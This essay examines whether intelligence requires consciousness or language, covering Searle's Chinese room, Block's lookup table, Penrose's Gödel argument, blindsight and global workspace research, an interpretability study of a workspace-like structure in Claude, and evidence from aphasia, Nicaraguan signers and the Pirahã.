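In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters listed as the reply, and passes them back. His answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does what the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He also came to believe that only a conscious being can really understand anything. If so, a theory that leaves out consciousness would explain only an imitation of intelligence.

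According to the essay in The New Atlantis, Searle's argument contains three claims. The first is that following the same formal steps as a person does not guarantee understanding, which is easy to accept because few people think a calculator understands algebra. The second is that a program could seem to understand when it didn't. The third and strongest is that no program could ever give a machine understanding. The essay argues that this does not follow from one program that fails. Searle originally had in mind a real program that answered questions about simple stories and was far more limited than one that could hold any conversation.

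The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that this assumes what it has to prove. He added that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. But Searle's critics can make the same complaint about him, since he takes it as obvious that the whole system understands nothing. The essay concludes that nobody can be sure either way.

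An unresolved debate about understanding is not enough to support the dependence argument. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance, their measure includes its effects, and if it doesn't, it has no practical importance for them. This will not satisfy someone who cares about understanding for its own sake. But if Searle's room could answer new questions about any subject, it would be solving problems, so it would have some intelligence in the sense used here. A theory could explain how it found the answers by describing the rulebook. Searle could accept all this and still deny that the room understood anything.

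### Does thought get its content from experience?

Some philosophers hold that there would be no thoughts without experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended a view of this kind in 2002, arguing that what a thought is about comes at least partly from what it is like to think it.

One argument for this view starts from an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A hunter sees a rabbit and reaches for his net. Someone who knew everything about his behaviour could say that he was thinking of a rabbit, or that he was thinking of a collection of connected rabbit parts, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also such a collection. The hunter is clearly thinking of a rabbit. Defenders say that his experience settles this, and that facts about causes and behaviour cannot.

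If they are right, a being without experience has no beliefs or goals of its own. Since intelligence includes the ability to reach goals, such a being would not really be intelligent, however well it performed. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by having the environment supply the reward, but they concede that in people the reward is internal, as with the pain of touching something hot. A critic could say that their measure takes the reward for granted, when the reward is what most needs explaining.

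The best reply is that catching rabbits does not depend on the difference between a rabbit and its joined parts, since a net that catches one catches the other. To explain how the hunter succeeds, a theory must include states in his brain that carry information about where the animal is and where it will run next. People also seem to have beliefs when they are not experiencing anything. For example, a woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Defenders of a link between belief and consciousness answer that this counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind.

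This objection is harder to dismiss than Searle's because it would make experience part of what intelligence is. But it depends on a disputed theory of meaning and on a definition of intelligence under which a system could solve every problem put to it and still not be intelligent. Anyone who adopts that definition needs a theory of experience, but explaining how people solve problems doesn't require adopting it.

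### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's objection, published in 1981, is that behaving intelligently does not prove intelligence. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, and storing them in a machine. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The machine is logically possible, although nobody could build it. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The machine would pass Turing's test, but it seems to have no intelligence of its own because the programmers did all the thinking.

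Legg and Hutter accept the consequence, saying that they do not care whether an agent succeeds by a clever method or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Chollet's definition fits most people's judgement better. The table consists entirely of built-in knowledge and never learns, so by his standard it has essentially no intelligence. Legg and Hutter report another solution from the computer scientist David Dowe, who suggested requiring the machine to represent its subject in a compressed form.

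Block's example is a good reason not to define intelligence by behaviour alone, but it does not show that the machine lacks intelligence because it lacks experience. A person works out an answer from limited knowledge, while the machine only looks it up. A chess program that searches through possible moves also works out what to do, and few people think it is conscious. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, and a theory can describe that processing without mentioning experience.

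### Penrose and Gödel

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, mentioned earlier, runs as follows.

(1) Suppose a mathematician's reasoning follows a set of rules, F, that a computer could carry out, so that F can prove everything she can establish.

(2) Suppose also that F is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its denial.

(3) Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that is true exactly if F cannot prove it.

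(4) If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

(5) The mathematician can follow this reasoning, so she can see that G is true.

(6) She can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first supposition.

Penrose concludes that no such set of rules could capture her understanding.

The weak point is (5). The reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can usually prove that conditional itself. To have an advantage over F, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be the set of rules behind her own thinking, and nobody knows that human mathematicians are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years deriving arithmetic from laws that he thought were sound. In 1902, when his second volume was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the laws led to a contradiction. It is also unlikely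 that anyone could write down the rules behind a human brain, let alone check them.

Turing discussed an earlier form of this argument in 1950. He agreed that every computer has questions it cannot answer correctly, but pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human mind has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who finds a question one machine cannot answer has outdone only that machine, because another might answer it.

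Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument is about what they can establish in principle. They do correct mistakes, and Frege accepted Russell's correction at once. But fixing known contradictions does not prove that there are no others. Gödel also showed that a consistent set of rules of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if a mathematician's reasoning followed such rules, one would expect her to be unable to prove them consistent.

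Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that mathematical understanding is not computation. To reach a conclusion about experience, Penrose also needs his claim that understanding requires awareness. If both claims were true, consciousness would be like the chromosomes in Morgan's experiments, an underlying fact that changes the result, and a theory of human intelligence could not leave it out. Legg and Hutter described possible evidence for this. If someone proved that no feasible machine could score above a certain level on their measure, and people scored above it, then something in people would not be computable. Legg and Hutter suggested that it might be consciousness, but they knew of no such limit on machines.

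## What does consciousness contribute to intelligent behaviour?

Human thinking might depend heavily on consciousness or hardly at all. If people can do something equally well with information they are not aware of, that ability does not depend on awareness. Researchers who test this usually establish what people are aware of by asking them, so their experiments are mainly about access consciousness. The experiments can provide evidence about experience only if people can report what they experience.

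### Seeing without awareness

In 2008 the neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man known as TN, who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain in two strokes. He was blind and normally walked with a stick. The researchers took away his stick and asked him to walk down a corridor where they had put boxes and other obstacles, without telling him they were there. He walked round all of them but was not aware of having seen or avoided anything.

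Some signals from the eye reach the rest of the brain without passing through the primary visual cortex, and these probably guided him. This was one man in one corridor, and other cues, such as faint echoes, are hard to rule out. But even if he used sight alone, he could only steer round a box as he came to it. He could not have told a nurse which box to move, because he did not know it was there.

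Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey found a similar limit in the same year in another blindsight patient, known as GY. When they asked him where a target had appeared in the blind part of his visual field, he was often right. They then asked him to name the place where it had not appeared. He could do this for targets he saw normally, but for targets in the blind area he tended to name the place where the target was, so the information influenced his answer even though he could not use it to rule that place out.

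The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight may be very poor conscious vision that patients hesitate to call seeing. If so, these cases are weaker evidence of what people can do without awareness. GY's mistakes are some evidence against his view, since a person who sees a target dimly can normally name the other place.

### Learning across a gap

Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) studied a much simpler kind of learning. A puff of air in the eye makes people blink, and if a tone comes before every puff, they begin to blink at the tone. In one version of the experiment, the tone was still sounding when the puff came, while in the other it stopped half a second to a second earlier. The participants watched a silent film during the training and afterwards answered true-or-false questions about the order of the sounds and puffs.

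In some experiments, people heard a tone before a puff of air hit their eye. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the pattern. When there was a gap between the two, only people who had noticed the pattern learned. Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, which people need for remembering events, learned normally when the two overlapped but failed when there was a gap. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) conclude from such work that people must be conscious of something to hold it in mind until a second thing arrives.

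But people might have noticed the pattern because they had started to blink. A later experiment also suggests that the rule has exceptions. Anat Arzi and colleagues (2012) played tones to sleeping people and followed them with pleasant or unpleasant smells. The sleepers began to sniff more deeply at a tone that had preceded a pleasant smell, even when no smell followed, and they still did so after waking. People can therefore learn at least some connections across a gap without awareness, unless the sleepers were briefly aware of the tones and then forgot.

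### Arithmetic without awareness

Asael Sklar and colleagues (2012) made a far more surprising claim, that people can do sums without consciously seeing them. They showed a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye and rapidly changing coloured patterns to the other, which can keep the sum out of awareness for a second or more. Participants then read aloud a number shown in plain view. They were slightly quicker when it was the answer to the hidden sum, in this case 2. The researchers reported this effect for subtraction but not for addition.

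Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann (2018) reanalysed the same data and found that the evidence for any effect was generally weak. The difference between subtraction and addition was not robust. They also could not tell from a participant's speed on a given trial whether the visible number was the answer, which should have been possible if people were solving each sum. Another group had already failed to replicate the original result.

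Such studies can also include the wrong participants. Researchers test whether each person could see the hidden items and keep only those who do no better than guessing. But someone who saw a few items can still score low through bad luck, so some partly aware people stay in the group. David Shanks (2017) showed that this alone can produce what looks like unconscious thinking.

Sackur and Dehaene (2009) tested a simpler arithmetic task. Participants added two to a digit or subtracted two, then compared the result with five. When the digit appeared too briefly to be seen, they could still do either step alone with better than chance accuracy, but they could not use the result of one step in the other.

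Without awareness, people can steer round objects, learn simple connections and perform a single familiar mental step. There is no good evidence that they can, while unaware, carry out several steps in a row or use information to resist a response which that same information prompts. A traveller who has missed the last train needs to do both. She has to combine what she remembers of the town with a bus timetable, and stop herself from walking to her usual platform.

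Hidden stimuli are also weak, which is one reason for caution. A digit that flashes for a few hundredths of a second leaves a faint trace in the brain, and the second step might fail for that reason, whether or not awareness matters. To separate the effects of strength and awareness, researchers need stimuli that are equally strong but reach awareness on only some trials.

### The global workspace

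Baars's global workspace theory could explain why awareness and multi-step thinking go together. In this theory, the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, which run mostly without awareness. The processes compete because only a very small amount of information can enter the workspace at once. People can report the broadcast information because the processes for speech receive it too. Any process can also use it and send back a result, which can then compete to enter the workspace.

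This arrangement lets processes work together in combinations that nobody has needed before. Connecting each of twenty processes directly to all the others would take 380 one-way links, but connecting each one to and from a shared hub takes only 40. Using the hub is slower, though, because it handles its contents more or less one at a time.

Dehaene and Naccache, who developed a version of the theory with the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, place the workspace in neurons with long fibres that link distant parts of the brain. They describe two signs of it, ignition and a bottleneck. An image too faint to see causes a small wave of activity that soon dies away, but a slightly stronger image causes ignition, in which activity suddenly spreads across the brain after about a quarter of a second and sustains itself. An image exactly on the threshold produces the full response on only some trials,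 so researchers can compare seen and unseen trials using the same image, which is difficult when the unseen stimulus is weaker. Because of the bottleneck, people busy with one task may fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, or may notice a second signal only after a delay of several hundred milliseconds.

They add a second requirement, self-monitoring. A system that shares information flexibly must also track what it knows, whether it has made a mistake and whether its current approach is likely to work.

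If the theory is right, a scientific account of how people solve new problems must include access consciousness, because the workspace is part of the mechanism. The theory has considerable support, although experiments that set it against its rivals have not confirmed all its predictions. Its implications for experience are much less clear. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is simply having it in the workspace. Block disagrees, partly because of experiments in which people seem to see more than they can report. In 1960 George Sperling flashed twelve letters in three rows, and people could name only about four of them. But when a tone immediately after the flash indicated one row, they could name most of the letters in it, whichever row it was. Block thinks they experienced all the letters but had access to only a few. Others reply that the brain briefly held all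 the letters, but people experienced most of them only as a blur of letter-like shapes.

### Learning as a sign of consciousness

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka looked for the evolutionary origin of consciousness in learning. They proposed that an animal is at least minimally conscious if it is capable of unlimited associative learning, where "unlimited" refers to how many different things the animal could learn in principle. Such an animal can learn that a new combination of features matters, such as a red light together with a buzz, when neither does alone. It can also build on what it has already learned, connect events across a gap in time, and change its behaviour when something good becomes bad.

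Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who had used unlimited heredity as a sign that evolution had reached fully developed life. Unlimited heredity needs so much other machinery that anything with it must also have the rest. They argue similarly that open-ended learning requires an animal to combine its senses, select what to attend to, hold information over time, assign values to things and distinguish itself from the world. Many scientists already associate these abilities with consciousness. By this standard, most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and octopuses and their relatives are conscious, and the first conscious animals probably lived in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

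The proposal is useful because biologists can test for learning in animals that cannot report anything. But someone who doubts that the listed abilities add up to experience has no reason to accept the step from learning to experience. Arzi's sleepers also learned across a gap without apparent awareness, which is a problem for one item on the list. Ginsburg and Jablonka can reply that they require all the abilities together. The proposal also concerns animals, in which these abilities evolved as parts of a living body, so it would be risky to apply it to a computer program that learns by quite different means.

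### The argument from evolution

The link between learning and consciousness in animals can support an argument that AI has a limit. Every highly intelligent animal appears to be conscious. Consciousness has drawbacks, including pain, fear and despair, so an animal that was just as intelligent without it should have had an advantage. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to produce such an animal from networks of neurons, which later inspired AI researchers, but it never did. On this view, high intelligence probably requires consciousness, and machines without it will eventually reach a limit. A defender can admit that this isn't proof and still insist that anyone who expects unconscious intelligence should explain why it never evolved in animals.

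Part of the explanation is that evolution has produced very few independent cases. Apes, dolphins and crows may not count as three, because mammals and birds share an ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago. If that ancestor was already conscious, its descendants may all have inherited consciousness from it. Similarly, every mammal, bird, reptile and amphibian has four limbs or descends from animals that did, but this does not show that walking requires four limbs, since insects walk on six. The octopus is a better case, because its last common ancestor with humans was probably a small, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. Even so, two or three separate origins are too few to support a claim about all possible intelligent systems.

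Selection also reaches only a small part of what is possible, because it has to modify existing animals and every intermediate form has to survive and breed. No animal has wheels and axles or sends messages by radio, but engineers have built both. An engineer can copy everything one machine has learned into another, run machines a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and develop a design that is useless until it is finished. A design that evolution never reached may therefore be easy to build.

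The claim that consciousness has disadvantages is also weaker than it looks. Suffering is bad for the animal, but selection removes it only if it reduces the number of offspring, and pain probably prevents more deaths than it causes. If Huxley was right that consciousness has no more effect on the body than a steam whistle has on a locomotive's engine, certain brain mechanisms may produce it with no added disadvantage. Selection would then not favour its removal, and an unconscious animal with the same mechanisms might be impossible even though consciousness had no effect on behaviour.

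The claim that every highly intelligent animal is conscious may also be circular. Chandaria and colleagues point out that people often judge animals to be conscious because they behave intelligently, and then find that intelligence and consciousness go together. They think this problem is real but only partial, because mammals and birds also resemble humans in ways that have little to do with intelligence, such as brain circuits for emotion, patterns of sleep, responses to anaesthetics and reactions to pain. But these comparisons favour animals similar to humans, and could miss simple animals that are conscious without being intelligent.

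The argument from evolution gives some reason to think that whatever accompanies consciousness in animals is useful, but it does not identify what that is. If it is the ability to share information and hold it in mind, a machine could have that ability, and the argument does not show that the machine would also need to feel anything.

### What the two may have in common

Juliani and colleagues tried to identify which part of consciousness is useful for intelligent behaviour by examining global workspace theory, attention schema theory and information generation theory. The last holds that consciousness lets a brain produce coherent experiences of its own instead of only reacting to what is in front of it. In their account, the workspace puts different kinds of information into a common form, the generator simulates situations that have not happened, and the attention schema adjusts what a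 creature attends to as its task changes. All three would help the creature learn new skills quickly.

Juliani and colleagues' example of all three working together is mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself acting in the past or future. A rat's brain can replay a route the rat has run and even simulate one it is about to run, but a person planning to move abroad can imagine living in a city she has never visited and behaving in ways she never has. The researchers suggested that an artificial system with this ability would almost certainly be more generally intelligent than the systems of 2022. Their description of AI is now out of date. They cited programs that had learned to play one video game and did no better than chance on different tasks within the same game.

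They left experience out of the link because they could imagine beings that behave exactly as people do but experience nothing, and beings with rich experiences that never act on them. These examples show that intelligence and experience are different concepts, but not that experience does nothing in actual people. Similarly, a person can imagine water that is not H₂O, but actual water still can't exist without its hydrogen.

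Chandaria and colleagues, who also separate intelligence from consciousness, suspect that the two overlap in practice for a reason. A generally intelligent system has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, judge which of its abilities might help, notice when its approach is failing and try something else, so it would benefit from the self-monitoring that consciousness requires according to several theories. They extend the idea to the body. An animal that must keep itself alive has its own reasons to act and does not need to be given a goal.

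They then give the main objection to their own idea. Scientists developed theories of consciousness mostly by studying humans, who are both conscious and highly intelligent, so some features usually listed as signs of consciousness may really be signs of intelligence. There are reasons, independent of any theory of consciousness, to think that self-monitoring helps a system solve new problems. But self-monitoring makes a system a better candidate for consciousness only if it is part of what makes humans conscious, and not just something that conscious humans also do. Nobody knows which is true, but a theory of intelligence needs only the claim about solving new problems.

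### A workspace in a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a workspace in Claude, the company's large language model. Such a model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It passes each piece of text through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that make the model likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. They averaged the effects over a thousand texts to find the patterns that make a word more likely in general, and called the set of these patterns the J-space.

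The researchers had chosen the patterns only for their connection with words the model might produce, but the patterns also took part in silent reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. The pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, replacements succeeded 70 per cent of the time in the Sonnet 4.5 version of the model.

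To check that these patterns were special, the researchers measured the model's whole representation of such an intermediate idea and split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Changing the inside part redirected the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the outside part from acting through the J-space.

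The model's division between flexible and routine work resembles the one in people. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passages were in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue a passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the researchers suppressed the most active J-space patterns throughout a range of layers. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but under the strongest suppression it got almost no questions with a hidden intermediate step right. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

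Dehaene and Naccache suggested that the team adapt tests psychologists use on people. In one, modelled on learning across a gap, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across long gaps but not when the two words were next to each other. In another test, similar to the one GY failed, the model read a description that implied France and had to name a different country. When the team removed the pattern for "France" from the early part of the workspace layers, the model wrongly named France about five times as often, but it could still name France when asked to.

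The match with the brain is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialised processes that compete for entry, and the information moves forward through the layers once instead of circulating as it does in the brain. They did find a limit on capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any layer. They also found something like ignition. When they gave the model a mixture of two country names, the early layers represented the mixture in proportion, and later layers settled on one country.

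Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's product, so outside checks matter. The company invited several, including one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on a different model. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*) accept that some of the model's internal representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not. They are less sure that these representations form a single connected system, and a workspace in Baars's sense would also have to link specialised processes and broadcast to all of them. The method also finds only patterns that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss an idea that takes several words to express.

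None of this establishes that Claude has experiences. Butlin and colleagues regard the findings as evidence of access consciousness but remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect the hard problem to disappear once scientists understand access consciousness well enough, but they stress that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and probably no sense of continuing from one conversation to the next. Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which theories one favours.

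Claude's own descriptions of experience do not help much. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space, Claude used flatter, more mechanical language to describe its stream of consciousness, and also to describe a person opening a letter from somebody they had not heard from in years. The suppression changed how Claude wrote about experience in general, so the result is no reason to think that its descriptions of itself report anything it feels.

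The findings are a problem for the argument from evolution whichever theory of consciousness is right. If being conscious is just having a workspace, training produced at least part of consciousness in a machine without anyone designing it to, and a barrier that stops unconscious machines might not apply. If experience is something more, a machine can reason in several steps using a mechanism similar to the one in people, and nobody has shown that experience would improve its answers. A defender of the argument can still say that Claude's workspace is incomplete and that the missing parts will eventually matter. To support this, they would have to name a kind of problem that people solve only when they are aware of it, and show that machines keep failing at it because they lack the same part.

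## Does human thought depend on language?

Step 1 also claims that human intelligence depends on language, which could be true in at least three ways. People might need language while they are thinking. They might need it only in childhood, to develop ways of thinking that later work without it. Or a society might need language to pass on what its members have learned, so that later generations can add to it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

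### Brain scans and aphasia

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people don't think in words, even though many hear a voice in their heads when they think. Researchers can find a person's language areas by scanning her brain while she reads sentences and while she reads strings of made-up words. The language areas, mostly on the left side, are much more active for the sentences. They respond to speech, writing and sign, and they handle both grammar and the meanings of words.

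The brain's language areas show little activity when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what somebody else believes. If people thought in language, these areas should be active during all of these tasks. Other parts of the brain do this work, including a network that becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. People with damage to that network become worse at solving new problems.

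The language areas do respond during at least one nonverbal task, thinking about pictures of events, though less than when people read descriptions of the same events. But people who have lost most of their language understand such pictures as well as anyone else. The activity may occur only because people tend to put what they see into words.

This is why studies of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, are more informative than scans. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men with damage to large areas of the left side of the brain. The men understood many single words but had almost no grammar. When they heard "The man killed the lion", they could not reliably choose between a picture of that and a picture of a lion killing a man. They got 49, 32 and 38 out of 100 such sentences right, and guessing would have given about 50.

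Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 is different from 13 − 59. The men got 40, 35 and 37 of 40 such subtractions right. They could also use brackets, which group numbers much as grammar groups words. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The men solved 45, 52 and 43 of 64 such problems, and made the left-to-right mistake only seven times between them.

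They were probably not doing the sums in number words either. Two of the three had trouble with number words but handled digits well. One of these two, a former university professor, wrote the correct word for a group of counters only 14 per cent of the time but always wrote the correct digit.

Most people with aphasia do worse than this. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that damage to some language areas went with poor exact calculation, but that this link disappeared once the researchers allowed for the severity of each person's aphasia. Strokes often damage neighbouring areas at once, which might explain why problems with exact numbers and problems with language tended to occur together. People may also usually remember some facts as phrases, such as "seven eights are fifty-six", and only some of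 them may have another method. But if even a few people can calculate after losing their grammar, adults do not need grammar to calculate.

### Keeping the voice busy

Another way to test whether people need language while thinking is to have them say something else at the same time. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a small rectangular room while an adult watched. The adult turned round with her eyes closed until she lost her sense of direction, then searched for the object. If all the walls are white, two diagonally opposite corners look identical, because each has a long wall on the same side. If one short wall is blue, only one corner matches the hiding place.

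Adults normally used the blue wall to pick the correct corner. In earlier experiments, rats and young children had searched both matching corners about equally, as though they could not combine the colour of the wall with the shape of the room. Adults did the same while repeating a recorded passage aloud as they listened to it, but not while clapping along to a rhythm. Spelke and her colleagues concluded that people use phrases such as "left of the blue wall" to combine the two kinds of information.

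This was good evidence at the time, but later experiments weakened it. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe (2008) found that people could use the coloured wall while repeating speech if they had clear instructions beforehand, or if the room was larger. A demanding spatial task disrupted the search at least as much as repeating speech did. Toddlers also use a coloured wall in a larger room, and Fedorenko and colleagues report that people with severe aphasia can still find their way around. Repeating speech probably interfered because it is hard to do while remembering something else.

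### Chomsky and Bickerton

Noam Chomsky holds that language is mainly an instrument of thought and only secondarily a means of communication. One of his arguments is that language is full of ambiguity, which a system designed for communication should avoid. In "Tom told his brother that he had won", for example, the listener has to guess who won.

Fedorenko and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this ambiguity. The speaker knows who won, so her thought isn't ambiguous even though her sentence is, and the two can't be the same thing. They add that ambiguity makes communication more efficient, because speakers can reuse short words and leave out whatever the listener can work out from context. A language with no ambiguity would need far more words and much longer sentences.

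A follower of Chomsky can answer that people think in the unambiguous structures behind words, not in strings of words, and that ambiguity appears only when they turn a structure into sound. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If "language" means whatever the brain uses to combine ideas, thought depends on language almost by definition. If it means the words and grammar that people learn, the aphasia studies are strong evidence against the theory. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull defends a view close to Chomsky's, that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory and offers no new experiments, so he gives little reason to doubt the aphasia studies.

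In *Language and Human Behavior* (1995), the linguist Derek Bickerton argued that syntax, the system for combining words into sentences, is the basis of both human thought and human consciousness. In his view, language gave people a second layer of mental representation, which let them think about things that were not in front of them. This layer could also observe the one below it, and he thought this made people conscious in a way that animals are not. As evidence, he pointed out that the brains of human ancestors grew for a very long time while their way of life hardly changed, so a large brain alone cannot have been enough to produce human thought.

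If Bickerton were right, a single theory of syntax would do much to meet both demands in step 3. But the men with aphasia had lost most of their syntax and could still work out what belonged inside a bracket. Bickerton's defenders might say that one combining mechanism serves both language and mathematics, and that brain damage had cut only language off from it. Varley and colleagues allow for this. The mechanism would then be more general than language, though, and people could use it without words.

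### Brother John on the train

A French-Canadian monk known as Brother John had epileptic seizures that left him awake but without language for minutes or hours. One long seizure began while he was on a train to Switzerland. He got off at his stop with his luggage, failed to get a room at one hotel, found another, and ordered dinner by pointing at a menu he could not read. He was solving much the same kind of problem as the traveller who has missed the last train, and as far as anyone could tell, he did it without inner speech.

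The philosopher Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, did not dispute the facts. He compared Brother John to a barefoot water-skier, who can ski that way only for short periods and only after starting on skis. Brother John had spent decades learning through language how trains and hotels work. The three men who could still calculate had likewise learned arithmetic long before they became ill, a point *The Psychologist* also made.

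Dennett thought that language turns brains into minds like ours. Simple animals try things out and repeat whatever works. Cleverer animals can test an action in imagination first and avoid actions that would kill them. People can also use tools that others have designed, and Dennett considered words the most important of these. Words let a person remind herself what she is trying to do, keep a long train of thought on course, and work out where she made a mistake. He asked his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head, and said he did not know whether a chimpanzee familiar with ropes, men and dustbins could imagine the same scene.

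He was also cautious about clever behaviour in animals, which Fedorenko and colleagues cite as evidence of thought without language. Beavers build impressive dams, but when a researcher played them recordings of running water, they covered the loudspeakers with mud. An animal can do something complicated without understanding it, so the best evidence comes from how it handles problems it has never met.

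Some deaf people grow up with almost no language and still learn mathematics, reason about causes and know a great deal about the world, though they often learn these things late. Dennett therefore went too far when he said that every idea in his lecture was probably out of reach for anyone without language, including deaf people who do not sign. But his reply about Brother John is sound, because someone who loses language as an adult can show only which abilities no longer need language, not whether those abilities needed it to develop.

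### Growing up without a language

Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no shared sign language. A school for deaf children opened in Managua in 1977 with 25 pupils, and by 1983 the city's schools had more than 400. The teachers tried to teach the children to lip-read and speak Spanish, mostly without success. But on the buses and in the school grounds, the children gestured to each other, and their gestures grew into a language. Younger children learned it from them and made it richer, so for some years people in the same city used more and less developed versions of the language.

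Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared eight of the older signers with ten younger ones. The task used pictures and hardly any language. As *Scientific American* describes it, two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy. The signers had to choose the picture that completed the story. To get it right, they had to realise that the boy who left would look under the bed, because he still believed the toy was there. Most children can do this at about age four.

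In 2001 the older signers, who were adults, averaged 0.5 on the false-belief task, against 3.8 for the younger group. They also used far fewer verbs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", averaging about one each compared with seven. When Pyers and Senghas returned two years later, the older signers used about four such verbs and averaged 1.5 on the task, against 2.6 for the younger group. They made this large improvement relative to the younger group as adults, after a lifetime of watching other people make mistakes. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language contributes something that social experience alone does not.

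The groups were small, but other studies point the same way. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults who had only the gestures they had worked out with their families. These adults could judge what another person could see but had trouble with false beliefs. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, added a control task about an out-of-date photograph. If someone photographs a cup on a table and then moves the cup, the photograph still shows it on the table. Thirty-four of 35 people passed, whatever their experience of language. The difficulty with false beliefs was therefore probably not a difficulty with out-of-date information in general.

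Grammar might help children understand false beliefs because a sentence can report a false belief and still be true. "Ana thinks the toy is under the bed" can be true even if the toy is in the cupboard. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes research in which deaf children's understanding of such sentences predicted how well they understood false beliefs, as did their vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that children without language miss thousands of conversations about what people think and why they were wrong. Language would then matter as a source of information, and children would not need to think in it.

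Fedorenko and colleagues favour an explanation close to the simpler one, partly because young children's language areas are already separate from their reasoning areas. *The Transmitter*, a neuroscience publication, also warns that a false-belief task tests only part of the ability to understand other minds. Both points limit what the Nicaraguan studies can show, but neither accounts for the difference between the groups. Adults with severe aphasia can pass false-belief tasks. Together, these findings suggest that people need language to develop a full understanding of false belief but can then use that understanding without language.

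The signers also took part in a spatial study that included searching for a hidden object in a room. The younger group, who had more consistent ways of signing where things were, did better. Pyers told *National Geographic* that such skills depend on acquiring a language, but that any language will do. The study supports the importance of spatial language better than the experiments on repeating speech do, though toddlers' success in larger rooms suggests that language only makes the skill more reliable.

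### Numbers without number words

The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues, including Fedorenko and Gibson, reported in 2008 that they have no word for "one". The word earlier researchers had translated as "one" seems to mean something like "a small amount". As the team took away ten objects one at a time, some people began to use the word when six were left.

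Frank's team laid out a row of spools of thread and asked Pirahã people to lay out the same number of balloons. They did this almost perfectly when they could see the spools. They made more mistakes when the team hid the row or dropped the objects into a can one by one, and the mistakes grew with the number of objects. So they understood that two groups can match exactly in number, but they had difficulty remembering an exact number once the objects were out of sight.

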